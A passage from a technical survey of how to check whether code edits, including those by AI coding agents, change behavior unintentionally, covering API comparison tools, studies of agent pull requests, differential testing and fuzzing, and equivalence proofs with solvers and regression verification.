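They also discarded about 10,000 reports that were wrong or that they could not confirm, and verified only about 23% of what the tool reported. More than 6,000 of the discarded reports concerned items that are technically public but that the maintainers had hidden from the documentation, often because macros need access to them. *Checking semver in the presence of doc(hidden) items* (Gruevski, 2023) describes a fix in version 0.25 that removed nearly all of these false alarms. The false alarms had been concentrated in a minority of packages, for which the tool was practically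 unusable.

A second source of false alarms remains. If a developer moves a function to another package and re-exports it from the old location, existing callers still work:

```rust
// old version
pub fn example() {}

// new version
pub use another_crate::example;
```

The tool nevertheless reports that the function has disappeared. *Four challenges cargo-semver-checks has yet to tackle* explains that rustdoc's output for a package leaves out the contents of items defined elsewhere. An earlier edition of the Rust Project plan attributes over 90% of real-world false positives to such items, apparently not counting the hidden ones. The developers do not seem to have fixed this, since the 2026 plan still lists it as an obstacle and the notes for version 0.50.0, from summer 2026, mention no fix. An agent that splits a package in two could therefore cause many false alarms.

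The tool also misses real breaks, such as a function parameter changing from a string to an integer, because its lints cannot yet compare such types. Simply checking whether the types differ would flag harmless changes, such as replacing `String` with "anything convertible to a `String`", which breaks no ordinary call. The developers plan to generate witness programs and check whether they compile. Until then, compiling the project and its tests will catch calls that a type change breaks within the project, but not in outside code.

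Some of the gaps follow from a deliberate choice. *Moving and re-exporting a Rust type can be a major breaking change* states that the developers would rather miss a real break than report a false one. That makes sense for a check that can block a release, but it makes a clean result only weak evidence that the interface has not changed.

### Python and other dynamic languages

In Rust and Java, the compiler can determine which items are public and what types they have. Python has only conventions for this. A leading underscore usually marks a private name, and a module may list its exports in `__all__`, but callers can ignore both. Type annotations are optional, so a function's signature may stay the same when its return value changes from a list to a generator.

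Renaming a parameter can break callers in Python but not in Java, where callers pass arguments by position. For example, renaming `discount` to `rate` breaks every Python call that contains `discount=0.25`.

Extracting the API surface is harder too. A tool can import the module and inspect it, as in the code above, but importing runs the module's code and may require its dependencies. It can parse the source instead, but then it misses functions the program creates at runtime. With either method, a decorator can hide the signature that callers depend on, because its wrapper may accept any arguments and pass them on.

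Comparing default argument values can raise false alarms. Python programmers often use a unique placeholder object as a default to detect a missing argument. Loading both versions of the code creates two different placeholders, so the tool reports a change even though nobody edited the line.

AexPy and pidiff are existing tools for Python. They compare two full versions of the source, which someone checking an edit always has.

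### How often AI edits change interfaces

Ferdous, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers*, compared pull requests (proposed sets of changes) by agents and by human developers in popular Python projects. They had only diffs, so they wrote a tool that reconstructs the old and new code around each change and looks for 17 patterns of potentially breaking change. It flagged 3.45% of 23,333 file changes by agents and 7.40% of 36,991 by humans. The rates varied with the type of task:

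| Task | Agents | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| New feature | 2.89% | 7.74% |
| Bug fix | 2.69% | 5.32% |
| Performance | 4.12% | 0.90% |
| Refactoring | 6.72% | 4.36% |
| Chores | 9.35% | 4.95% |

The refactoring figure is the most relevant to unintended changes because refactoring is supposed to preserve behavior. However, some refactoring requests include renaming a public function, and the study did not check whether the changes were requested.

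Ferdous and colleagues found potential breaks in 11.3% of the agents' pull requests and 21.18% of the human ones. Their counts imply an average of one or two flagged files per affected agent pull request and roughly ten per affected human one, so a small number of large human pull requests could account for much of the difference.

The tool's flags seem fairly reliable. In a sample of 94 flags, one reviewer confirmed 90 and a second confirmed 88. But nobody checked how many breaking changes the tool missed, and a flagged function may have no users outside the project.

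In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested agents on narrower tasks, such as filling in the missing body of a function or moving a function to another file. Without running the resulting code, they parsed it into *syntax trees*, which represent its structure, and compared these with reference solutions. In almost every setting, the agents changed the target function's signature in under 5% of cases. They more often changed surrounding code that they should have preserved, with the rate reaching 21.5% in one setting.

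The highest figure came from Qwen3-Coder-30B, a relatively small model, running in the smolagents agent framework. The same model changed surrounding code in only 1.33% of the same tasks when it ran in OpenHands, another framework, so the rate depends heavily on the editing tools. Claude Sonnet 4.5, running in Claude Code, changed surrounding code in 0.17% of the tasks. All of the models date from 2025.

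Another of their measures, "Body Change", is easy to misread because on code generation tasks it compares only docstrings, the descriptions at the top of functions. It leaves out the rest of the body because a correct solution may use different code from the reference. The measure reached 59.33% on these tasks for GPT-5 in OpenHands. Rewording a docstring is over-editing, but it almost never affects what the program does. For tasks that move a function, the measure compares the whole body, so those figures could include real behavior changes.

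None of these figures is a rate of unintended behavior change. Renaming a local variable changes the syntax tree, even though the function still does the same thing. Replacing `<` with `<=` changes the tree only slightly but may alter many results.

### Behavior changes behind an unchanged signature

Patch A and Patch B change no signatures in the invoice module, so an interface comparison finds no differences for either. That is correct for Patch B, but the comparison misses that Patch A turns a blank price into zero.

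More detailed signatures would not reveal the change in `parse_price`. With type annotations, it would take a string and return a float in both versions. Python signatures do not list exceptions. Java methods must declare some exceptions, but not `NumberFormatException`, which a Java version of `parse_price` would probably throw.

Such changes are common in published libraries. In *Has My Release Disobeyed Semantic Versioning?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2022) examined 546 version pairs from 21 popular Java libraries, looking only at updates that should be compatible. In patch releases, 0.38% of API methods had a breaking change in their signature, and another 1.10% kept their signature but appeared to have a breaking change in behavior. In minor releases, the figures were 1.04% and 4.06%.

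Their tool, Sembid, estimates behavior changes without running the code. It follows each public method's calls and groups the internal methods that changed. For each version, it then traces backward from each group's output to the inputs and conditions that influence that output, and builds a graph of these dependencies. If the two graphs differ enough and the difference can reach the public method's output, Sembid reports a break. On 671 methods that Zhang and colleagues labeled by hand, it found 90% of the breaks, and 81% of its reports were correct, so its counts for the 21 libraries are estimates.

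The comparison must follow internal calls because few behavior changes occur in the public method itself. Of 180 real breaks that Zhang and colleagues studied, 86% came from a change in an internal method. In one, a developer of the networking library HttpCore replaced an `if` with a `while` in code for reading input. No signature changed and the unit tests passed, but certain input made the new version loop forever.

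Sembid is also less suitable for checking whether an edit did only what the instruction asked, because it has to ignore harmless changes and treats typical bug fixes as harmless. In the commits that Zhang and colleagues reviewed, the most common kind of fix was an added condition that accepts or rejects more inputs. Patch A's special case for an empty string has this form, so a tool with similar rules might detect the change to `parse_price` and still not report it.

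Existing tests often miss behavioral breaks too. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier study in which unit tests caught only 13 of 126 real breaks. They also examined 500 public methods whose underlying code had changed but whose old tests still passed, and found an input that would have revealed a break in 27.4% of the methods.

Running the tests of other projects that use a library can help find such breaks, and a tool called DeBBI speeds this up. But Zhang and colleagues point out that the approach is limited by what those tests cover.

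Many edits have no outside projects to test against, but the old version is always available, so differential testing can check directly for unintended behavior changes.

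## Running both versions on new inputs and comparing results

Differential testing runs both versions on the same inputs and, like recorded tests, uses the old version's output as the expected result. A project has to store and maintain recorded tests, but it can discard a differential testing input as soon as the two versions agree on it. This lets developers try thousands of inputs, all aimed at one particular edit.

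### The procedure

1. Find functions that a test can call and that lead to the changed code.
2. Load each version in its own environment, with the same dependencies.
3. Generate inputs for those functions.
4. Run both versions on each input, starting from the same state.
5. Remove harmless variation, such as timestamps, from the results.
6. Compare what is left, and rerun any input that shows a difference.
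7. Shrink each such input to a smaller one that still shows the difference.

The first step takes some care because the changed code is often in a private helper function. A test that calls the helper directly may pass it values that no other code would. The test may also break when an edit reorganizes the code without changing what the program does, a problem that *SemaDiff* (2026) describes for unit tests in general. Calling public functions largely avoids both problems.

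*DiffTestGen* (Hu, Cadar and Pradel, 2026) automates this step for Python projects. The tool builds a call graph, a map of which functions call which others. From a changed private function, it follows the graph backward to functions that the project's users can call, and keeps up to five of the shortest routes. In the invoice module, `parse_price` is public and can also be reached through `invoice`.

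The two versions need to run in separate processes because Python stores each imported module under its name. If both run in one process, importing the second may silently return the first, and the comparison will find no differences. Each version also needs its own copy of any list or other mutable argument, because otherwise the old version could change the input before the new version receives it.

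### Trying it on the two patches

The code below compares two versions of `parse_price`, loaded as `old` and `new`. It uses Hypothesis, a Python library that generates inputs from a description and checks an assertion on each one.

```python
import copy
from hypothesis import given, settings, strategies as st

def observe(function, *args):
    args = copy.deepcopy(args)
    try:
        outcome = "returned", repr(function(*args))
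    except Exception as error:
        outcome = "raised", type(error).__name__
    return outcome, repr(args)

@settings(max_examples=1000)
@given(st.text(alphabet="$ .,0123456789", max_size=8))
def test_parse_price(text):
    assert observe(old.parse_price, text) == observe(new.parse_price, text)
```

The function `observe` records the return value or exception type, and the state of the arguments after the call. The test fails on the empty string with Patch A because the old code raises a `ValueError` and the new code returns 0.0. It passes on every input with Patch B.

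Shrinking is easier to see with `invoice`, which takes a list:

```python
price_lines = st.lists(st.sampled_from(["$4.50", "3.25", " 2 ", "free", ""]))

@given(price_lines)
def test_invoice(lines):
    assert observe(old.invoice, lines) == observe(new.invoice, lines)
```

Suppose this test first fails for Patch A on the list `["3.25", "", "$4.50"]`. Hypothesis then looks for a smaller input that still fails, as *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (2026) explains. Here it would end with `[""]`, which makes it obvious that the empty string triggers the failure. Patch B again shows no difference.

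The price totals in this test never have more than two decimal places, so the requested rounding doesn't change them. If the samples included "0.125", the test would also report the differences caused by the requested rounding, for both patches.

### Removing harmless variation

Two runs of the same code can give different results, and a comparison that ignores this will raise false alarms. The usual ways of handling this variation can hide real changes.

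| Variation | Treatment | Real change it could hide |
|---|---|---|
| Order of items in a set | Sort before comparing | A new order that callers notice |
| Timestamps | Freeze the clock or mask the time | A wrong date |
| Random numbers | Give both versions the same seed | A fault that other seeds would trigger |
| Floating-point rounding | Allow a small tolerance | Any change smaller than the tolerance |
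| Memory addresses, temporary paths | Replace with a fixed word | A file saved in the wrong place |

For prices, a tolerance of 0.01 would hide the requested edit because it would treat 8.0625 and 8.06 as equal. Even with the same random seed, the comparison can produce a false alarm. If the new version draws one extra random number near the start, every later draw changes, even though the program may be just as correct.

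Special values can also cause false differences. Python's `float` converts the text "nan" to a value that does not equal itself, so comparing the returned numbers directly would report a difference for Patch B. The code above avoids this by comparing the `repr` text of the numbers.

Controlling the cause of variation between runs, for instance by freezing the clock, is usually safer than editing the results afterward. Some variation will remain. Hu and colleagues mask incidental details such as timestamps, then run each test again on both versions and discard it if either version's result has changed. As with a test suite, running the old version twice and comparing the results shows how much variation is left.

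### The chance of missing a difference

Suppose a fraction p of the inputs that a generator produces would reveal a difference. If the generator draws n inputs independently, the chance that none of them reveals it is

```text
P(miss) = (1 - p)^n
```

If a difference affects 0.1% of inputs, 1,000 samples will therefore miss it with probability 0.999^1000, or about 37%. The table gives this probability for other values.

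| Share of inputs that differ | 100 inputs | 1,000 inputs | 10,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | almost 0 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

Bringing the chance of a miss down to 5% takes about 3/p inputs, which is 3,000 for a difference that affects 0.1% of them.

The value of p depends on the generator as well as the edit. A generator that picks a string length from zero to eight at random produces the empty string one time in nine, so it will expose Patch A almost immediately. A generator that imitates real prices never produces the empty string, so p is zero and running more inputs does not help. The formula also assumes independent inputs, so it does not apply directly to methods that choose each input based on earlier results.

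### Random inputs and coverage-guided fuzzing

Testing on random inputs is fast, since a small function can often run thousands of times per second. It works well when many inputs reveal the difference but poorly when the two versions differ only under a rare condition, such as one particular customer number.

*Coverage-guided fuzzing* improves on this by keeping inputs that reach new code and making small changes to them. It would help with Patch A, where the special case has its own line, but less with an edit that changed `round(..., 2)` to `round(..., 3)`, because every call would follow the same path as before.

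Most fuzzers produce raw bytes, so someone has to write code that turns the bytes into valid inputs. *DIFUZZI* (Dristi and Dwyer, 2026) uses a language model to write this code. For a binary search, the model writes a generator that produces sorted lists of distinct integers and a target that is sometimes in the list. The tool checks that the generator runs on 100 random byte sequences and that the old program accepts the resulting inputs. If a check fails, the model receives the error messages and can try again, up to three attempts in total. Fuzzing then continues for 1,000 distinct inputs or 60 seconds.

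Dristi and Dwyer tested the tool on 500 pairs of small Python and Java programs. Half of the pairs matched a program with a copy that had one small alteration, and the other half matched it with a separate solution to the same problem, written by a person or a model. Among pairs that behaved differently, the tool detected all of the altered copies and 92% of the separate solutions. Three language models that judged the pairs by reading them detected 95% to 100% of the altered copies but only 51% to 82% of the separate solutions. The models also proposed inputs to show the difference, but these often failed to do so. Only 11% of the inputs that Qwen 2.5 Coder proposed for the separate solutions worked.

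The labels for these pairs come from the benchmarks' own tests, so the 92% covers only differences those tests can reveal. The programs are also self-contained, which makes them much easier to fuzz than a function deep inside a large project.

### How often refactorings by language models change behavior

Refactoring is a good test case because every difference in behavior is unintended. In *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, Dristi and Dwyer (2026) asked six language models to simplify or speed up Python solutions to benchmark problems, and to return the code unchanged if they could not improve it safely.

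*Analyzing and Mitigating Surface Bias in Code Evaluation Metrics* (2025) uses a fuzzer to test refactorings on 2,000 inputs for each function and 1,000 for each complete program. It counts a refactoring as non-equivalent if even one output differs, and repeats each fuzzing run five times to reduce the effect of chance.

| Model | Non-equivalent refactorings |
|---|---|
| Codestral | 35.14% |
| StarChat2 | 34.24% |
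| CodeLlama | 26.23% |
| Qwen-2.5 | 22.01% |
| Olmo-3 | 21.73% |
| GPT-4o | 18.58% |

Requests to simplify code and requests to speed it up each led to behavior changes about 26% of the time, although simplifying usually takes less restructuring. Newer models may do better.

The benchmarks' existing tests missed 202 of the 933 non-equivalent refactorings (21.65%). APPS, the benchmark with the most tests per problem, had a slightly higher miss rate than the other two, perhaps because many of its tests run the same code paths.

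As Liang and colleagues point out, these percentages apply only to the 3,538 refactorings, out of 4,368, that were left after filtering. The rest timed out or failed to compile, and some of the timeouts could also be behavior changes, such as a loop that no longer ends. Of the refactorings that changed behavior, 21.65% still passed the tests, which is 5.7% of all 3,538.

### Inputs from language models

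A language model can read both versions and propose inputs likely to make them behave differently. This helps test conditions that random inputs rarely meet, but each input takes more compute to generate, and the model can be wrong about what the code does. Haroon and colleagues found that the tests models generate depend more on how much text has changed than on what the change does, so small edits with large effects often go unnoticed. Running the proposed inputs and giving the model the results partly makes up for this.

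*Mokav* (Etemadi, Su and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to search for inputs on which two versions of a program give different outputs. The model receives both versions and an example input on which they agree. The tool runs the example and looks for a variable that takes a value in one version that it never takes in the other, since this often points toward the difference. The model then generates ten inputs, which the tool runs on both versions. If none gives different outputs, the tool gives the model the results from the first one and prompts it for more, for up to ten rounds.

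Etemadi and colleagues tested the tool on 1,535 pairs of programs from Codeforces, a programming competition site. Each pair contained one person's last wrong answer to a problem and their first correct one, so the two programs always differed in behavior. With GPT-3.5, the tool found an input that exposed the difference for 58.9% of the pairs in the first round and 81.7% after ten rounds. A single prompt that showed the model only one version and asked for 100 inputs succeeded on 37.3%. Pynguin, a test generator that does not use a language model, succeeded on only 4.9%, largely because it had no information about what kind of input the programs take.

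Most of the benefit came from the example input. Without the results of running the code, the tool still succeeded on 79.4% of the pairs. When Etemadi and colleagues also removed the example input, the rate fell to 26.3%. Anyone building a similar tool should therefore start with a real input from an existing test or log.

The tool did worse on long programs, succeeding on 96% of the shortest tenth of the pairs and 72% of the longest tenth. The edit distance between the two programs was not significantly related to success. The tool also did poorly when finding the input required exact arithmetic. In one pair that it never solved, the edit replaced `int(n / k)` with `n // k`. These give the same result for ordinary numbers, but when k is 1 and n is 2^53 + 1, the first loses the final 1 to floating-point rounding. This matters because the program then checks whether the result is odd.

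DiffTestGen applies a similar loop to whole projects. It gives the model information on how to reach the changed functions and measures *union coverage*, the share of changed lines that tests execute, counting removed lines in the old version and added lines in the new one. The tool marks each changed line that no test has executed and prompts the model for a test that executes it. In Patch A, the unexecuted line is `return 0.0`, so the prompt would lead the model to test the empty string.

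Hu and colleagues ran it on 463 pull requests from four large Python libraries: keras, marshmallow, pandas and scipy. It exposed a behavioral difference in 78.2% of them and reached a union coverage of 90.7%. On the 439 pull requests in the larger of their two datasets, it took an average of about 16 minutes and cost about four cents per pull request.

On those 439, it found differences in 350. Testora, an earlier tool by Pradel, found them in 251, or 277 when it generated five times as many tests at the start. Adding only the information about how to reach the changed code raised Testora's count from 251 to 330, and adding only the coverage feedback raised it to 261. In one keras pull request that changed a single line, all of Testora's tests failed because they tried to import a module that did not exist.

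The 78.2% does not measure how often unintended changes are detected, because most pull requests are supposed to change behavior, and many of those without a detected difference only adjusted types or reorganized code. Hu and colleagues confirmed five regressions among 70 pull requests where only DiffTestGen found a difference.

*Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways to generate tests that pass on the old code and fail on the new. Tests written without seeing the edit exposed a difference in at most 3.6% of edits. Showing the model the edit and treating it as a bug raised this only to 4.0%.

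A third method reached 7.9%. The model inferred the purpose of the edit and listed possible mistakes in carrying it out. It then put each mistake into a copy of the old code and wrote a test to detect it, and the tool ran those tests on the real edit. Becker and colleagues reported 41 differences to engineers, who confirmed that 8 were bugs. The rates at Meta are far below DiffTestGen's, probably because a difference counts at Meta only if an assertion fails, while DiffTestGen counts any change in printed output.

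### Running a changed function by itself

Sometimes a project will not build, or no test can easily reach the changed function. *ChangeGuard* (Gröninger, Souza and Pradel, 2024) runs the function anyway by supplying made-up values for any that are missing. When the code reads an undefined variable or calls a missing function, a small neural network predicts the type of value needed, such as an integer, a string or a list. The tool then picks a value of that type, often one that appears in the code.

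The tool gives each version its own copy of the same input values, then compares their return values, arguments, printed output, exceptions and calls to outside functions. It repeats this with new values until it finds a difference or has completed 300 runs, each taking about one second. More runs would add little, since runs 200 to 299 revealed only one further difference.

Gröninger and colleagues collected 299 edits to single functions from ten Python projects and labeled 224 of them by hand as changing or preserving behavior. The remaining 75 were unclear.

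| True effect of the edit | Result | ChangeGuard | Existing tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes behavior (131) | difference found | 91 | 10 |
| | no difference found | 12 | 29 |
| | inconclusive | 28 | 92 |
| Preserves behavior (93) | difference found | 27 | 2 |
| | no difference found | 48 | 18 |
| | inconclusive | 18 | 73 |

ChangeGuard reported a difference for 118 edits and was correct for 91 of them, a precision of 77.1%. In total, 131 edits changed behavior, so its recall was 69.5%. The existing tests' recall of 7.6% understates how well they detect changes when they run, since 92 of the 131 edits had no test results, in some cases because the project did not build. The tests caught 10 of the other 39, or about 26%.

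One edit that the tool caught came from Scrapy, a library for collecting data from websites. The developers wanted to simplify how the program looks up its limit on retries. With shorter names, the edit looks like this:

```python
# old version
limit = general_limit
if "limit" in options:
    limit = options["limit"]

# new version
limit = options.get("limit") or general_limit
```

If a request sets the limit to 0, the old code does not retry. The new code treats the 0 as missing and uses the general limit instead. The developers noticed and fixed this several days later.

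Gröninger and colleagues also asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to improve functions while preserving their behavior. ChangeGuard reported a difference for 87 of 187 refactorings by GPT-3.5 and 143 of 258 by GPT-4. Of 30 reports sampled for each model, 21 were correct for GPT-3.5 and 16 for GPT-4. If the samples are typical, about 33% of GPT-3.5's refactorings and 30% of GPT-4's changed behavior, not counting changes that the tool missed. These rates are similar to the higher ones in the fuzzing study, although these functions come from real projects.

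### Inputs that no caller sends

A difference on an input that the program will never receive is usually a false alarm. For example, if the invoice module never passes `total` a list of dictionaries, its users won't notice an edit that changes the error raised for such a list. Most tools therefore restrict the inputs they test, but the restriction can exclude inputs that would reveal an unintended change.

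DIFUZZI, for example, accepts a generator only if the old program runs normally on its inputs. In the evaluation, the old program failed on 8 of about 459,000 inputs. For `parse_price`, a generator that produced the empty string would fail this check, because the old code raises an error on it. The model would then rewrite the generator to avoid empty strings, and the fuzzer would find nothing wrong with Patch A.

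ChangeGuard has the same weakness for a different reason. It tries the empty string, but because invented values often cause meaningless crashes, it counts an exception only if the function raises it explicitly or an assertion fails. The old `parse_price` fails inside Python's own `float` function, so that run would be inconclusive. DiffTestGen, by contrast, counts cases where only one version fails.

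It is safer to generate some invalid inputs on purpose and then check whether a real caller could send them. If the same difference appears through a public function, it deserves attention. The empty string is an example, because `invoice([""])` shows the difference too, and an invoice could plausibly contain a blank line. A published library's callers are unknown, so any input that a public function accepts or rejects could matter to someone.

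### Hidden state, databases and networks

The result of a call may depend on a file, a setting or a value that an earlier call stored, as well as on its arguments. Both versions have to start from identical copies of this state, and the comparison has to include the state they leave behind. If `invoice` saved its total in a database and returned only an invoice number, the return values could match while the stored totals differed. DIFUZZI would miss this because it compares only return values and printed output.

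Some differences appear only after several calls. If an edit makes a function store its results for reuse, the first call may return a correct result and the second an outdated one. Finding this requires running both versions on sequences of calls, and the number of possible sequences grows quickly with their length.

Testers need a substitute for network services, since running both versions against a live payment service could charge a customer twice. They commonly record the service's responses to the old version and replay them to both versions. A request from the new version that has no recorded response is itself a difference to report.

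Comparing outgoing calls also produces false alarms. ChangeGuard does not run outside functions, so it has to treat any change in the calls as a change in behavior. This caused 21 of its 27 false alarms, in which the edit moved, removed or altered a call without affecting what the program does. Running the real functions in an isolated copy of the system would avoid many of these but take more work to set up.

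### When the comparison finds no difference

A clean result means that the two versions' observed behavior matched on the inputs tried. If 1,000 inputs drawn independently at random from a generator show no difference, then with 95% confidence, at most about 0.3% of the inputs it produces would show one. This limit does not apply to inputs that the generator cannot produce.

Matching results are even weaker evidence of unchanged behavior if the changed code never ran. ChangeGuard labels a comparison inconclusive when no run reaches a changed line or when every run crashes for reasons unrelated to the edit. This happened for 46 of the 224 edits, and reporting them as clean would be falsely reassuring.

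Even conclusive results are often wrong. ChangeGuard judged 60 edits as probably preserving behavior, but 12 of them (20%) had changed it. In the full set of edits tested, 58% changed behavior, and the share of wrong judgments would be lower in a set where fewer did.

A useful report includes how many inputs ran, how the tool generated them, which changed lines they executed and what the tool compared. For Patch B, it might record that the tool ran 1,000 strings of up to eight characters, that these executed all changed lines of `parse_price`, and that the tool found no difference in return values, exception types or arguments. That is good evidence for a price parser, but ruling out a difference on every other string requires a proof or a method such as symbolic execution, which analyzes whole groups of inputs at once.

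## Proving that unedited behavior is the same

Equivalence checking analyzes the code instead of sampling its behavior, so a proof covers every input in the stated domain, including those nobody would think to test. However, it works on far fewer programs than testing does.

### What a proof has to establish

Let D be the set of inputs under consideration, and let obs(f, x) be whatever the check observes when f runs on input x, such as the return value or the type of an exception. A run that never ends also counts as an observation. The usual definitions of equivalence differ in which inputs they cover:

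```text
full          obs(old, x) = obs(new, x) for every x in D
partial       the same, but only where both versions finish
bounded       the same, but only where no loop runs more than k times
conditional   the same, but only where x satisfies a condition C
```

*Regression verification of unbalanced recursive functions with multiple calls (long version)* (Sayedoff and Strichman, 2022) describes partial equivalence as the most common definition of equivalence. Under this definition, if an edit makes a function loop forever on some input, the two versions still count as equivalent, because the new version never returns a wrong answer for that input. The HttpCore edit that replaced an `if` with a `while` could therefore pass a check for partial equivalence.

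Bounded equivalence covers only runs in which each loop stays within a set number of passes. The loop in Patch B removes one leading dollar sign on each pass, so a bound of two covers only strings with up to two of them. *ARDiff* (Badihi, Akinotcho and colleagues, 2020) gives two and five as typical bounds, and both would miss a difference that first appears on the sixth pass. Some tools can also check whether any loop could run past the bound. If no loop can, the result holds for all runs.

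Conditional equivalence suits an edit that is meant to change some behavior, because the condition C can exclude the inputs that the request concerns. *Partial Contracts Suffice* (Charalambous, Menezes et al., 2026) uses the condition to select inputs that the old version already handled correctly, so a bug fix can change behavior on the others. If a badly written condition excludes every input, the proof succeeds without establishing anything.

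### Why the general problem is undecidable

No algorithm can decide equivalence for every pair of programs. To see why, take any program P and consider these two functions:

```python
def old(x):
    return 0

def new(x):
    run_silently(P)
    return 0
```

If `old` returns 0, and `new` runs a program P and then returns 0, the two functions are fully equivalent exactly when P eventually stops. A tool that always decided full equivalence correctly would therefore solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. The same is true of partial equivalence, because if `new` returned 1 instead of 0, the two functions would be partially equivalent exactly when P never stops.

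With a finite domain and bounded loops, the question becomes decidable, but answering it can still take too much computation. Two 64-bit integers have 2^128 possible combinations, and solvers often fail to reach an answer when the arithmetic is complicated. A practical tool therefore returns a proof, a difference or "unknown".

### Why small edits make it easier

Two versions of a program usually share most of their code. Godlin and Strichman, in *Regression verification*, give three reasons why this makes it easier to prove that the versions behave the same. Nobody has to specify what the program should do, the problem splits into smaller ones, and in most practical cases a tool can automatically find the relation it needs between corresponding loops.

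The splitting relies on *uninterpreted functions*. These are placeholders about which a solver knows only that equal inputs give equal outputs. Strichman and Godlin, in *Regression Verification*, an early proposal for C programs, replace a function with a placeholder if its text is the same in both versions and it calls no other functions. The solver then uses this rule:

```text
if    the arguments are equal
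      and every global variable that the function reads is equal
then  the return values are equal
      and every global variable that the function writes is equal
```

Suppose a patch rewrites only `parse_price`. If a tool proves the old and new versions equivalent, it doesn't need to do further work on `invoice` or analyze `sum` or Python's number formatting, because the text of `invoice` is unchanged and everything it calls behaves as before.

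If that proof fails, as it would for Patch A's version of `parse_price`, `invoice` may also behave differently even though its text is identical, and so may every function that calls `invoice`. The rule also assumes that a function's result depends only on its arguments and the variables it reads. A function that reads the clock breaks this assumption unless the tool treats the time as another input and gives both versions the same time.

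### Comparing syntax trees

The cheapest method is to parse both versions and compare their syntax trees. In Python this takes one line:

```python
ast.dump(ast.parse(old_source)) == ast.dump(ast.parse(new_source))
```

The comparison ignores comments, spacing and line breaks, and treats `1000` and `1_000` as the same number. Commercial tools such as Semantic Designs' *Smart Differencer* also detect consistent renaming, which would cover the renamed variable in Patch B's `invoice`. In Python, allowing renaming only for local variables is safest, since callers may pass parameters by name.

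If the trees match, the two functions behave the same as long as everything they call also behaves the same. The rare exceptions are programs that inspect their own source code or line numbers. Patch B's `parse_price` has a very different tree from the original's, so proving the two equivalent takes a stronger method.

### Following dependencies from the changed functions

A tool can also start from the functions whose trees differ and follow the dependencies outward, marking everything that calls those functions, uses their results, or reads a variable or file they write. Unmarked code behaves as before. For a patch that changes only `parse_price`, the tool would mark `invoice` but not `total`.

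This takes seconds on most projects, but it would mark `invoice` even if the new `parse_price` did exactly what the old one did. *Interprocedural Semantic Change-Impact Analysis using Equivalence Relations* points out that a more precise analysis could save developers from testing and reviewing the parts of a change that are only refactoring. The check can also miss affected functions if the dependency map is incomplete, which can happen in Python because a program can choose which function to call from a string at run time.

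Dependency analysis is still a good first step because it tells the more expensive methods where to look.

### A solver query worked by hand

*Symbolic execution* runs a function on a symbol that stands for any input. At each branch, it follows both sides and records the condition that leads to each. This produces a list of paths, each with a condition and an output. A solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of formulas, can then look for an input on which the original and edited versions differ.

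Take a function that computes the shipping charge for an order, where `total` is a whole number of dollars:

```python
def shipping(total):
    if total > 50:
        return 0
    return 5
```

Suppose an edit replaces `total > 50` with `total >= 50`. Each version has two paths, so there are four combinations. Writing t for the total, they are:

| Old path | New path | Totals that take both | Old result | New result |
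|---|---|---|---|---|
| t > 50 | t ≥ 50 | 51 and above | 0 | 0 |
| t > 50 | t < 50 | none | 0 | 5 |
| t ≤ 50 | t ≥ 50 | 50 | 5 | 0 |
| t ≤ 50 | t < 50 | 49 and below | 5 | 5 |

A total satisfies the query if it takes both paths in a row where the results differ. The third row has such a total, t = 50. The old version charges $5 and the new version charges nothing, so 50 is the counterexample and the versions are not equivalent.

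Now suppose the edit replaces `total > 50` with `total >= 51`:

| Old path | New path | Totals that take both | Old result | New result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t > 50 | t ≥ 51 | 51 and above | 0 | 0 |
| t > 50 | t < 51 | none | 0 | 5 |
| t ≤ 50 | t ≥ 51 | none | 5 | 0 |
| t ≤ 50 | t < 51 | 50 and below | 5 | 5 |

The results differ only in the second and third rows, and no integer fits either row. The four rows cover every possible total, so this proves the versions are equivalent on all integers.

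The Z3 solver does the same work from a short script:

```python
from z3 import If, Int, Solver

t = Int("t")
old = If(t > 50, 0, 5)
new = If(t >= 51, 0, 5)

solver = Solver()
solver.add(old != new)
print(solver.check())   # unsat: no such total exists
```

For the edit to `total >= 50`, the script would print `sat`, and `solver.model()` would return the counterexample.

The same query can check an edit that is supposed to change behavior. If the instruction was "Ship orders of exactly $50 free", then `total >= 50` is the right edit and the difference at 50 is the requested one. Adding `solver.add(t != 50)` excludes that difference. The solver then finds no differences, which proves that the edit did not change the behavior for any other total.

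### Symbolic execution on larger functions

A solver query for a real function can have thousands of paths. *Differential symbolic execution* (Person, 2009) describes a method that reduces this work by replacing blocks of code that are identical in both versions with placeholders, even inside a changed function. If an edit leaves a complicated loop alone, the tool may never have to unroll it. The method can also report which sets of inputs the two versions handle differently and what each version does with them, which helps someone decide whether a difference was requested.

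Placeholders can also hide a fact that the proof needs. In one example from Badihi and colleagues, both versions set `acc = 200`, and the edit replaces the number 200 with `acc` in a later formula, so the two formulas always give the same result. But if a placeholder hides the assignment, the solver can give `acc` another value and report a difference that could never occur.

Their tool, ARDiff, starts with all the placeholders and removes them one at a time when the proof fails, beginning with simple statements outside loops. They compared it with their own implementations of differential symbolic execution and IMP-S, which uses dependency analysis to discard parts of the formulas that the edit cannot affect. The test programs were Java methods averaging 34 lines, with many loops and a lot of difficult arithmetic.

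| Method | Equivalent pairs proved, out of 73 | Different pairs detected, out of 69 |
|---|---|---|
| Differential symbolic execution | 35 | 27 |
| IMP-S | 51 | 36 |
| ARDiff | 63 | 38 |

All three methods were better at proving programs equivalent than at showing that they differ. Differential testing is better at showing differences, so it makes sense to run tests first and attempt a proof only if the tests find no differences.

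### Regression verification

Symbolic execution has trouble with loops because it has to unroll them. *Regression verification* handles loops by induction. The tool RVT, which grew out of Strichman and Godlin's proposal, turns each loop into a recursive function. It then works up from the bottom of the call graph, replacing each pair of functions with a shared placeholder once it has proved them equivalent.

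Sayedoff and Strichman explain that, for a recursive function, RVT replaces the recursive calls in both versions with the same placeholder and tries to prove that the rest of the two bodies agree. This assumes that the inner calls agree in order to prove that the outer ones do, which is valid because any run that finishes has an innermost call that makes no further calls.

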